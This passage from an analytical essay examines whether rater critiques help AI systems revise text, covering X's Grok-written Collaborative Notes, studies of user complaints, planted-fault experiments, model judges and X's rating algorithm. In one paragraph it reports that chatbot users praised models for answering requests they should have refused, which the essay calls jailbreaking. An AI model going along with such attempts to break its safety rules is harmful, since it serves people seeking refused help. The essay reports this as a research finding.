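A second equation estimated how the rise in scores varied with who made the suggestions. Scores rose by 0.037 more when at least one suggester had rated more Collaborative Notes than the median, and by 0.034 less when at least one was ideologically extreme (a rater factor above 0.5 or below -0.5). Years on the program and the right to write notes had no clear effect. De and colleagues think that strong partisans may push a note in a direction that pleases fewer people. That is plausible, but partisans may equally be drawn to posts on which no wording would please both sides, and the equation does not control for topic.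 The two effects are nearly equal and opposite, so they roughly cancel out for a suggester who is both very active and very partisan, as many of these contributors seem to be.

De and colleagues propose that X choose suggestions by how well similar ones have worked in the past, instead of leaving the choice to a language model. This seems premature because, with current data, such a rule would favour comments on policy and neglect complaints about sources, and the evidence for doing either is thin.

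### Whether the suggestions caused the gains

Across all the notes that Grok rewrote, both the last version and the best-scoring version scored significantly higher than the first, though the scores of individual notes rose and fell between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained the most, followed by those with four to six, then those with two or three. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback "drives meaningful quality gains". Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a much less interesting explanation.

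Rewriting only the notes that score low can create the appearance of improvement. Suppose every note in a batch deserves a score of 0.10, but because each has only a few ratings, half score 0.00 and half score 0.20 by chance. The system rewrites the notes that scored 0.00. If the new versions are no better, chance will again give half of them 0.00 and half 0.20. Their average rises from 0.00 to 0.10, although no note has improved. If the system keeps rewriting each note until it scores 0.20, every rewritten note will eventually seem to have improved.

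The equation does show low scores tending to rise. The coefficient on the previous score is −0.67, so if one note starts 0.30 below another, it gains about 0.20 more. De and colleagues read this as a sign that poor notes have more room to improve. Luck would have the same effect. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and luck, and rewriting changes only the luck. Then the expected coefficient is

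−(variance of luck) / (variance of luck + variance of quality),

which comes to −0.67 if luck accounts for two-thirds of the variation in scores. That would be a lot of luck, but it is not absurd for scores that can rest on five ratings.

Other evidence also suggests that the scores are unsteady. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied 184 million ratings of ordinary notes and found that about 20% of raters had given about 80% of the ratings. When they reran X's public scoring code with some raters left out, they found that whether a note reached Helpful status often depended on a few dozen very active people.

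A further problem with the best-scoring version is that De and colleagues could identify it only after seeing all the scores. The highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the first, even if the text hasn't improved. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of three equally good versions will beat the first by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of seven by about 1.35, so longer chains exaggerate the improvement more. The last version is a fairer comparison, though the stopping rule in the example above still biases it.

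Each version also had a partly different set of raters. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, 30.5% rated the third and 21.7% the fifth. The scoring model adjusts for how generous raters are and which side they lean toward, but with so few ratings the adjustment is imprecise. The most direct check would be to compare returning raters' ratings of both versions. That comparison could still be biased, because X notifies contributors when it uses their suggestions, and they may come back to approve their own edits.

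The equation avoids some of these problems because it accounts for the previous score. Luck in that score can't easily explain why adopted challenges did better than other adopted suggestions, so it seems likely that at least some challenges improved the notes. But the equation covers only 285 of roughly 8,500 rewrites, because both versions needed a score and Grok had to have adopted at least one suggestion. Since every rewrite in the analysis used some advice, the results can suggest which kinds work better but can't show that using advice is better than using none.

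Grok might have done as well without the suggestions, just by looking for evidence again. More evidence often appears in the hours after a post, and each rewrite gives the model another chance to find it. X's Community Writer already makes repeat attempts, trying again on undecided notes after one hour and after three, as Miller and colleagues describe. X could test the value of suggestions by hiding them from Grok in a random half of rewrites. It could also repost some notes unchanged, as new versions, and see how much their scores rose.

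### Why X shows so few of the notes

Even after rewriting, few Collaborative Notes are shown. Only 1.8% reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone over the same period. The 1.8% figure counts each version as a separate note, which could make the feature look worse than it is, since a post needs only one good note. Even if every Helpful version were on a different post, though, only about 3% of the posts would have one. Collaborative Notes also had the lowest average helpfulness scores and did worse in every topic De and colleagues examined, though the gap was smaller for fitness, science and technology.

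De and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of raters. The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters across all its versions, against 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so most Collaborative Notes had no realistic chance of reaching that status. Rewriting makes the shortage worse. If twelve raters are spread evenly over three versions, each version gets only four, too few to calculate a score.

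In Purnell's figures for ordinary notes, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes that received a verdict either way, the rates were 88.8% and 68.5%. A low Helpful rate can therefore occur even when many of the notes are decent, because too few people rated them.

Still, the shortage of ratings would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If Collaborative Notes with ten ratings did as well as other AI notes with ten ratings, at most about one in eight Collaborative Notes could have reached ten. That is possible with a median of five, particularly if X counts each version separately. The notes may also be less helpful. Their low average score doesn't show whether they are, because the scoring algorithm pulls notes with few ratings towards zero.

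De and colleagues can only guess why so few people rate these notes. They suggest that some contributors may dislike working on AI notes, and that others may feel they are expected to write something and so do nothing. If the second guess is right, asking for critiques reduces the number of ratings, which X needs in order to act on those critiques. They recommend making clear that suggestions are optional, inviting newer contributors to take part, and carrying ratings over from one version to the next. Because a new version may have fixed the fault a rater objected to, they would adjust the old ratings, using people who rated both versions to estimate how other raters' opinions would have shifted.

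Collaborative Notes also take longer to get a verdict. De and colleagues measure the time from a note's first version to the first verdict on any version, so the total includes time spent on rewriting. Including that time is fair because readers see nothing until a note gets a Helpful verdict, and a correction does less good once most people have already seen the post.

The posts may be harder, or less widely seen. Of the 10,600 posts with a Collaborative Note, 76.5% had no other note. This makes the comparison with ordinary notes less fair, but it also means the feature reaches posts that other writers pass over. Of the posts where a Collaborative Note became Helpful, 65.9% had no other Helpful note, which at the rates above comes to between 100 and 250 posts in three months.

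## Whether a critique tells the model anything it could not find itself

De and colleagues saw scores rise after Grok's rewrites, but they did not compare these with rewrites made without suggestions. To test whether a critique adds anything, the same model could revise the same text once with the critique and once without it. If the revision made with the critique is reliably better, the critique contained something the model did not find by rereading.

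### Why beating the original is not enough

A revision can improve on the original for two reasons. If Q is the quality of a text, then

Q(with critique) − Q(original) = [Q(without critique) − Q(original)] + [Q(with critique) − Q(without critique)].

The left-hand brackets contain the gain from a second look, and the right-hand brackets contain the gain from the critique. If Grok would have found the council's March notice by searching again, the rater's comment about Elm Street adds nothing. For a fair comparison, both revisions need the same search tools and number of attempts.

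Language models can gain almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five language models and paid annotators answer questions, then review their own answers and decide whether to change them. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2%. All five models got worse at guessing the star ratings that went with film reviews, with squared errors rising by 5% to 29%. The annotators improved on both tasks.

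Tao and colleagues explain this with information theory. They argue that a model's first answer gives the model no new information about the right answer, so conditioning on that first answer cannot reduce uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators received no outside information either and still improved. A maths question also contains everything needed to answer it, so more thought can help without more information. The five models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. But the experiment shows that researchers need to measure the gain from a second look rather than assume it.

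### Complaints in ordinary chats

Chatbot users give feedback without being asked when they reply to an answer they dislike. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for such replies in two large collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. The paper sorts the feedback into five types, illustrated here with an invented chat about the libraries.

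| Type of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant open today, not open last year." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, Elm Street reopened in March." |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Which branches are those?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks." |

The researchers read 108 conversations message by message. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the counts were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Almost all of the later feedback was negative. These rates are probably too high for chats in general, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set in which annotators had already marked feedback, and the WildChat sample was small. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about 10% of 159,134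 WildChat queries asked for some kind of revision.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users thanking models for answering requests that the models should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were "jailbreaking", or persuading a model to break its safety rules. Training a model to repeat praised answers would partly train it to be jailbroken, so the researchers concentrated on complaints.

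From each collection, they took 1,000 requests that had led to a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each. They gave the model the request, the old answer and the complaint for one answer, and only the request for the other. A reward model then compared the answers in pairs, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request. The table gives the share of pairs won by the answer named first.

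| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint in view | LMSYS, request only | WildChat, complaint in view | WildChat, request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Using complaint against old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Using complaint against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

Beating the original answer is weak evidence that a critique helped. In the top row, GPT-4o-mini beat the original answers more than four times in five without seeing any complaint, mainly because it was a stronger model than the ones that had written them. More than half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small early chatbot.

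In the bottom row, the complaint gave no advantage even when the reward model was given it. When the reward model was given only the request, answers that used the complaint lost badly. So the complaints changed the answers in ways that the original request did not suggest.

This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the complaint, because the model that started from scratch never saw the old answer. A model that revises a poor answer may keep its structure and some of its mistakes, so seeing the old answer could have cancelled out any benefit from the complaint. A third version, written with the old answer but without the complaint, would have separated the two effects.

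Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. They tested the models on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer questions from WildBench.

| Source of requests | Model trained | MTBench, from scratch | MTBench, using complaints | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
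| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on MTBench in three of four cases but hurt on WildBench in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below the 26.0 it had before training.

One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench questions, which are about 500 tokens (word pieces) long, compared with 92 for MTBench, already contain the details of what the user wants. During training, the model sees the original request paired with an answer that meets a wish the user expressed only later. It may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a question is short and vague but hurts when it is detailed.

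Detection errors may also have contributed to the poor WildBench results. GPT-4o-mini picked out the complaints automatically, and in the conversations that people had read in full, only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback were actually negative feedback. If it did as badly on the training conversations, many of the "complaints" were ordinary follow-up questions, and the results would reflect the detector's errors more than the content of users' complaints.

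### Planted faults

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback had been useful all along and that the evaluation had missed it. To show this they needed texts whose faults they knew. They took 500 hard questions, mostly on software, maths and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one fault in each answer. It did this in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers:

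- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It left out a crucial detail. For instance, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users.
- It replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, such as "greater than".

Gemini also wrote three short user comments for each fault. The most detailed explained how to fix it, another only pointed it out, and the briefest was something like "Nope." Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and agreed that 92% were now wrong. In creative writing, only 59% of the altered texts were clearly worse, so the researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

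Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without the fullest comment. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper lists Qwen's rates as 80.8% and 49.2%, so the comment raised its repair rate by 32 to 35 percentage points, compared with 9 for Gemini.

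Both versions started from the same faulty answer, which fixes the main flaw in the earlier comparison. But without feedback, the model was asked only for a better response and was not told that the answer was wrong. Part of the gain could therefore come from telling the model that the answer was wrong, which a "not helpful" rating alone would also do. The shorter comments can be used to estimate that part.

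| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the full gain came from feedback that something was wrong, and the other two-thirds required written comments. Qwen's largest single gain came when the comment gave the fix as well as the problem, which suggests that it often could not work out the right answer from a description of the problem alone. The researchers tested the shorter comments on only 400 answers per model, so Gemini's gains of about three points per step could be due to chance, while Qwen's pattern is clearer.

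Lee and colleagues found much larger gains on 1,000 exam-style problems in 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A model passed a problem only if its answer met every requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% on the first attempt and 31.3% after four rounds of revising on its own. When the researchers told it after each round which requirements it had missed, it reached 94.7%. When they showed it the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed, it reached 75.8%, so it had failed mostly because it didn't know what the graders wanted. When they told models about only half of the items, the models fixed most of those and left most of the others unchanged.

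The feedback in this benchmark came from the same checklist that the graders used, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. Such feedback is more like a marking scheme than a rater's critique, since a rater may notice one fault in ten and get it wrong. Still, the half-checklist result suggests that a correct critique of one fault leads the model to fix that fault but not to find the rest.

### Judges that prefer the unrepaired answer

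Despite the evidence above that critiques help, a reward model's scores showed no benefit from them in the chat logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions of each answer without seeing the critique. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised the answers with planted faults, the judge chose the revision written without the critique in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%.

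That need not be a mistake, since both revisions had usually repaired the fault and the one written without a critique may have improved other things. The researchers therefore selected the cases where only the revision written with the critique had repaired the fault. They tested the 1,000 real chats in the table the same way.

| Faults and reviser | Cases | Judge chose repaired answer | Judge chose unrepaired answer | Tie |
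|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that if a model cannot find a fault when revising, it or a related model will also miss that fault when judging. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the critique.

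Other research makes shared blind spots plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. But the 15-point difference could also have a simpler cause, which is that subtle faults are harder for any model to notice and to repair.

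Blind spots also can't account for all of the judge's mistakes. When the researchers had the judge compare each original answer with its faulty copy, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases. Even if all its errors had fallen among the 205 hard cases, it would have chosen correctly in more than three-quarters of them. When the two answers also differed in wording and layout, it chose correctly in only 54.6% of those 205 cases. So in many cases the judge detected the fault when it was the only difference, but missed it when there were others.

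In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers took answers that a first revision had failed to repair and had Gemini revise them again, with or without the critique. In the 123 cases where only the critique led to a repair, the judge chose the repaired answer 34.2% of the time. It seems to have favored more polished answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, found a related leniency. About 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

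This partly explains the earlier results on chat logs. It fits the comparisons in which the reward model was given the request but not the complaint, where answers that used the complaint won 19% and 9% of the time. It can't explain why those answers won only 48% and 44% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint too. The weak old drafts, the noisy detector or a preference for polished answers may explain those figures.

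A developer who uses a model judge to filter revisions for training risks discarding the very ones that improved because of a critique. Showing the judge the critique is an easy precaution, but it creates another problem.

### How well the result holds in real chats

In the real chats, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of complaints when it saw them and 70% when it did not. Qwen resolved 53% and 26%, respectively. The evidence for these gains of 19 and 27 points is much weaker than the evidence for the gains on planted faults, though the gains look as good.

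The main difficulty is that the researchers counted a revision as a success if a model judge decided it addressed the user's complaint. This is reasonable for planted faults, since the comment describes a fault that is known to be there, but in a real chat the user may be mistaken. If a user wrongly insisted that Elm Street had never closed, the judge would count a revision as a success only if it repeated the mistake. The judge also applies this test to the model that never saw the complaint. Some of the gain must therefore come from the model doing what the user asked, whether or not the user was right, and the experiment can't show how much.

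The judge's decisions were also unreliable. Cohen's kappa between the judge and a human annotator was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for 63 real cases, not far above chance. Kappa can be low even when two judges usually agree, if nearly every case gets the same verdict, and the researchers do not report how often the two agreed. Random errors by the judge would make the gain look smaller than it is, while giving credit for any visible response to the complaint would make it look larger. Either is possible, because the human check did not separate revisions made with the complaint from those made without it.

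The same labels determined which real cases went into the comparison of judges. The finding that a judge chose the repaired answer in only 34% of real chats is therefore less reliable than the 54.6% figure for planted faults, where the researchers knew what was wrong.

Finally, Gemini 3 Flash filtered the complaints from the real chats, keeping those it judged would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The experiment used only the 47.9% that passed. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions in a sample of 165. The gains therefore come from the more useful half of the complaints, and the experiment did not measure what a developer would gain by using them all.

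Planted faults have the opposite weakness, because they make the critic unrealistically accurate. Gemini wrote each comment about a change it had made itself, so the comments were always right. The experiment shows that a correct and specific critique helps a model, and that it helps a weaker model more. It can't show how often real raters write such critiques. The prompts also didn't let either model look beyond the conversation for new information, as Grok does on X. With a search engine, a model might find more by itself, and the most valuable comments would be those that supply information its searches miss.

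### Wrong, vague and personal feedback

People often call all unhelpful feedback "noise", but it can fail in different ways, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose three raters comment on the library note:

- "Elm Street never closed." This is specific and wrong. It needs checking against a source, because some models follow such comments anyway.
- "Misleading." This may be true, but it only tells the model to look again. More raters saying the same thing would make a fault more certain without locating it.
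- "Say when Oak Street opens on Sundays." This is clear and may be useful to the person who wrote it, but most readers of the post don't need it.

Vague feedback can do slight harm. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Gemini only that an answer was wrong, it repaired 79.6% of the swapped causes and effects, compared with 84.8% when they gave no comment. The difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 cases. But a model told only that something is wrong may change a part that was right.

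Feedback that expresses a personal preference is the easiest kind to mistake for a correction. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The revised recipe is better for that user, but training a model to give it to everyone who asks for pasta would make the model worse.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule. A comment states a requirement if every fully correct answer to the original request already has the property it asks for, and an option if only some do. For example, "Elm Street reopened" states a requirement for a note on how many libraries are open, while "make it vegan" states an option for a pasta recipe. A comment that is vague, contradicts the request or changes the subject gives no direction for improving the answer.

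The researchers used Qwen3-8B to split users' replies in real chats into separate points, and it classed 19.4% as requirements, 42.9% as options and 37.7% as neither. Fewer than a third of the usable points, those in the first two groups, were requirements. That is lower than the 47.9% of complaints that Gemini judged generally useful, but the two shares are hard to compare because Qwen sorted everything in a user's next message, including new requests.

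The full system trained a model's default behaviour on requirements only, and a separate component learned when an option was worth applying. This system scored 69.7% on a test of following instructions. The score fell to 67.6% when the default behaviour was trained on requirements and options alike, and to 67.3% when the options were discarded. These differences are small, but both changes also lowered scores on two other tests.

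In the same research, a model annotator found feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable and that identified a problem in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Adjusting for task type barely changed the gap. Any experiment with invented critics, including the one with planted faults, therefore probably overstates how much a typical human comment can help.

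Feedback can also come from someone who cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models learn each night from the attempts that simulated users had seemed happy with that day. In one set of customer-service tasks, the customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had changed their booking. The system read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, a Community Notes rater who ticks "Good sources" without opening the link does not know whether the sources are good.

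Personal feedback is probably less of a problem on Community Notes than in chats, since a comment on a note is useful only if it improves the note for readers in general. Wrong comments are a bigger worry on Community Notes, because a rater may dispute a claim simply from being on the other side of the argument.

### When words speed up learning

The experiments so far concern a single revision. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies in theory how quickly a learner can improve over many attempts if it receives comments instead of scores. The learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as a draft, and receives a comment on it. Each action also has a reward, which the learner never sees. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about what is true and what is wanted, and rules out those that the comments contradict.

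They illustrate the value of different comments with a hidden solution of L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. The problem's difficulty, which roughly reflects how many attempts the learner needs, depends on the feedback the learner gets after a failure. The last column is for L = 5 and S = 10.

| What the learner hears | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten possibilities |
|---|---|---|
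| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What that step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | a constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether its whole answer is right has to try combinations of steps. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time, so the number of possibilities to try is the sum of the options at each step rather than their product. A correction also removes the guessing within each step. This ranking of the three kinds of feedback matches the results for planted faults, but the measured gains were far smaller than the theory predicts. The theory assumes a learner with no information about which steps are likely, whereas Gemini could repair 86% of the faults without any comment.

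The general result depends on a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise a learner who had heard comments on all the earlier ones. If comments reveal a lot about reward, the sequence is short. Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, HELiX, has a total shortfall over T attempts, compared with always choosing the best action, that grows no faster than roughly

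T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N measures how many meaningfully different hypotheses there are. Dividing by T shows that the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero, although slowly: halving this limit takes 16 times as many attempts. With a better-behaved way of checking hypotheses, it takes four times as many.

The proof needs three assumptions. In plain terms, they are:

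- The true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out how good any action would be if a given hypothesis were true.
- The learner can tell how well a comment fits a hypothesis.
- Comments can contain errors, but on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if one further condition holds. Whenever two hypotheses disagree about how good an action is, comments on that action must help to tell them apart. Critiques do not always meet this condition. A request for a better link, for example, doesn't show whether the rater thinks the note is worth showing, so the developer still needs the rating.

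The researchers tried a practical version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing and checking the hypotheses. It outscored the same model reasoning its way to one move at a time. They caution that language models may not propose varied enough hypotheses or score them fairly. The comments in these games also come from a program that knows the board.

The assumption about errors is the hardest one to defend when the raters are human. It allows for occasional misreadings of a source, because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. It fails if many raters share a false belief or object to the same true statement, since a wrong hypothesis may then fit the comments best. Collecting more comments from the same raters would only increase the weight the learner gives to that hypothesis.

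## Partisan raters and scoring by agreement across viewpoints

Shared errors are a particular danger on Community Notes, because politics can give thousands of raters the same reason to dislike a note. X therefore gives more weight to approval that comes from both sides of the political divide. This method works for ratings, and X has adapted it to tags, but a written critique provides almost none of the data it needs.

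### Three reasons for the same verdict

Suppose the library note now has the right number of open branches, and three raters still mark it "not helpful". The first wrongly remembers Elm Street as closed. The second accepts the number but thinks the note misses the point because shorter opening hours matter more. The third wants the mayor to lose the next election and votes down anything that makes the city look better. All three ratings are recorded as zeros, but the reasons behind them affect training differently.

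Honest errors mostly slow training down, as long as raters make them independently. If each rater gets the verdict wrong one time in five, a majority of eleven raters is wrong only about 1% of the time.

More ratings don't remove disagreement that comes from raters' values rather than from errors. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the average rating depends on how many people from each side rated it. Another thousand ratings from the same group would only measure that group's politics more precisely, and a policy trained on the average would learn to write text that appeals to whichever side rates more.

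Strategic ratings can do the most harm because the rater chooses which notes to misrate. Someone who wants to keep corrections off one party's posts has the most reason to vote against accurate notes that other people like, and those are the notes a model should learn from.

Raters can also use a less visible strategy, voting for the verdict they expect to win. Since September 2022, X has let contributors write notes only after they build up a record of ratings that match notes' eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis of disagreement fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their politics and how they rated it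 fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The researchers interpret this as minority raters learning to conform. It could also mean that raters became less partisan, or the notes themselves may have changed, since Elon Musk bought Twitter in the middle of the period. If the researchers are right, some ratings reflect raters' guesses about how others will rate, and a developer can learn little about the text from them.

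### Who flags and rates what

Allen, Martel and Rand found early evidence of partisanship on Birdwatch in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Contributors were more likely to challenge posts from the other party, and less likely to find notes by the other party's supporters helpful. Politics therefore affects which posts get notes, before anyone rates those notes.

Nudo and colleagues looked for the same thing in 18.2 million later ratings of notes on posts by accounts whose party they could identify. They gave each rater with at least 30 of these ratings a leaning between −1 and 1. Approving of a note that criticises a Republican's post, for example, counts as leaning Democratic, and rejecting it counts as leaning Republican. The average rater was near the middle, at −0.08, but the most active tenth clustered towards the two ends, with more of them on the Republican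 side. Raters also kept returning to posts by the same people. The number of different authors they dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen at random.

This measure can make accurate rating look partisan. A rater who sees only correct notes on Republicans' posts and approves of them all gets the most Democratic score possible. Nudo and colleagues also cite evidence that contributors flag Republican posts more often, and that raters' politics cannot fully explain the gap. Still, honest rating alone is unlikely to explain why the busiest raters divide so sharply into two camps.

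When the researchers removed the ten busiest raters and rescored the notes, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (3%) lost that status. Some may have lost it only because they had fewer ratings, since a note near the threshold can drop below it when ratings are removed. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the change came from this, but the researchers report no such test.

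### The scoring equation

X's core model predicts the rating r that rater u gives to note n, where "helpful" is 1, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "not helpful" is 0:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's friendliness, or how much more generous they are than other raters.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the approval that the other terms don't explain. This is the helpfulness score.
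- f_u f_n is the rater factor multiplied by a matching factor for the note. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

All these values are unknown at first, and a program adjusts them until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. Which side gets the minus sign is arbitrary.

For example, suppose μ and i_u are zero, every left-leaning rater has a factor of −1, every right-leaning rater has a factor of +1, and raters can give any value from 0 to 1. Eight of the ten raters lean left.

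| | Left's rating | Right's rating | Plain average of ten ratings | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Note B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

For note A, the two equations are i_n − f_n = 0.95 and i_n + f_n = 0.35. Adding them gives 2i_n = 1.30, so the intercept is 0.65 and the note factor is −0.30. For note B, the intercept is 0.70 and the note factor is zero. Note A has the higher plain average because most of the raters were on the left, but note B has the higher intercept.

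In this simple case, the intercept is the mean of the left's average rating and the right's average rating. This stops the larger side from outvoting the smaller one, but it does not require both sides to approve. A note with 1.0 from the left and 0.40 from the right would tie with note B. X therefore also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, to screen out lopsided notes. Note A passes here only because the raters' factors are so extreme. If they were −0.5 and +0.5, the same ratings would give note A a factor of −0.60, and X would not show it.

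The single axis is another limit. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one number per rater to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, the factor can account only for disagreements along the main axis. If people on the left and the right dislike AI-written notes equally, their dislike lowers the intercept, and a developer would see it as a fault in the note.

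### The penalty on notes with few ratings

A note with one enthusiastic rating should not get top marks. When X fits the model, it adds a penalty for large values to the prediction errors, so it minimises

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²),

with the penalties summed over raters and notes. The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the factors, so the model attributes approval to politics where it can and to the note's quality only where it must.

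Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, translates the intercept penalty into about nine "ghost ratings" of zero that every note starts with. If q is the average rating after subtracting the other terms, and k is the number of ratings, then

score = q × k / (k + 8.97).

A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to become Helpful. With five raters from each side, note A would score 0.34 and note B 0.37, so X would show neither. If the ratings stayed the same, note B would pass with 12 ratings and note A with 15.

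An uneven crowd makes things worse. With eight raters on the left and two on the right, solving for the intercept and factor together gives intercepts of about 0.30 for note A and 0.31 for note B, assuming that the penalty on the factor scales the same way. Because the model penalizes the factor less than the intercept, it attributes some of the approval for note B to politics, even though the right liked the note just as much.

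The designers accepted such losses on purpose. *Community Notes by X* quotes the original Birdwatch paper, in which they said they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about letting every good one in. By Laprevotte's figures, a third of the roughly 530,000 undecided notes that passed all the core model's other tests would reach Helpful status if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

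The penalty can even make a favourable rating lower a note's score. With 12 ratings, note B scores 0.401. Suppose a thirteenth rater, who likes nearly everything, marks it "helpful", and only 0.3 remains after the model subtracts that rater's friendliness. The score falls to 0.396, which puts the note below the bar. A developer who used the change in score as a reward would give the text-generating model a negative reward for a favourable rating.

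### Organised raters

Manipulation on X is hard to measure because nobody knows which notes deserved to pass. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20,000 notes of known quality and 10,750 raters, then ran X's public code on the ratings.

The algorithm withheld many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. It withheld only 1.3% of them in a small test where everyone rated everything, but around 40% or more when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. The share rose above 80% when raters differed widely in how generously they rated, presumably because a few ratings are not enough to tell a good note from one that happened to get generous raters.

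Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who voted against notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, no helpful note was approved. X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with the final verdicts, and this caught most bad raters while they were few. Above that share, the bad raters changed the verdicts, so their ratings no longer stood out as disagreeing.

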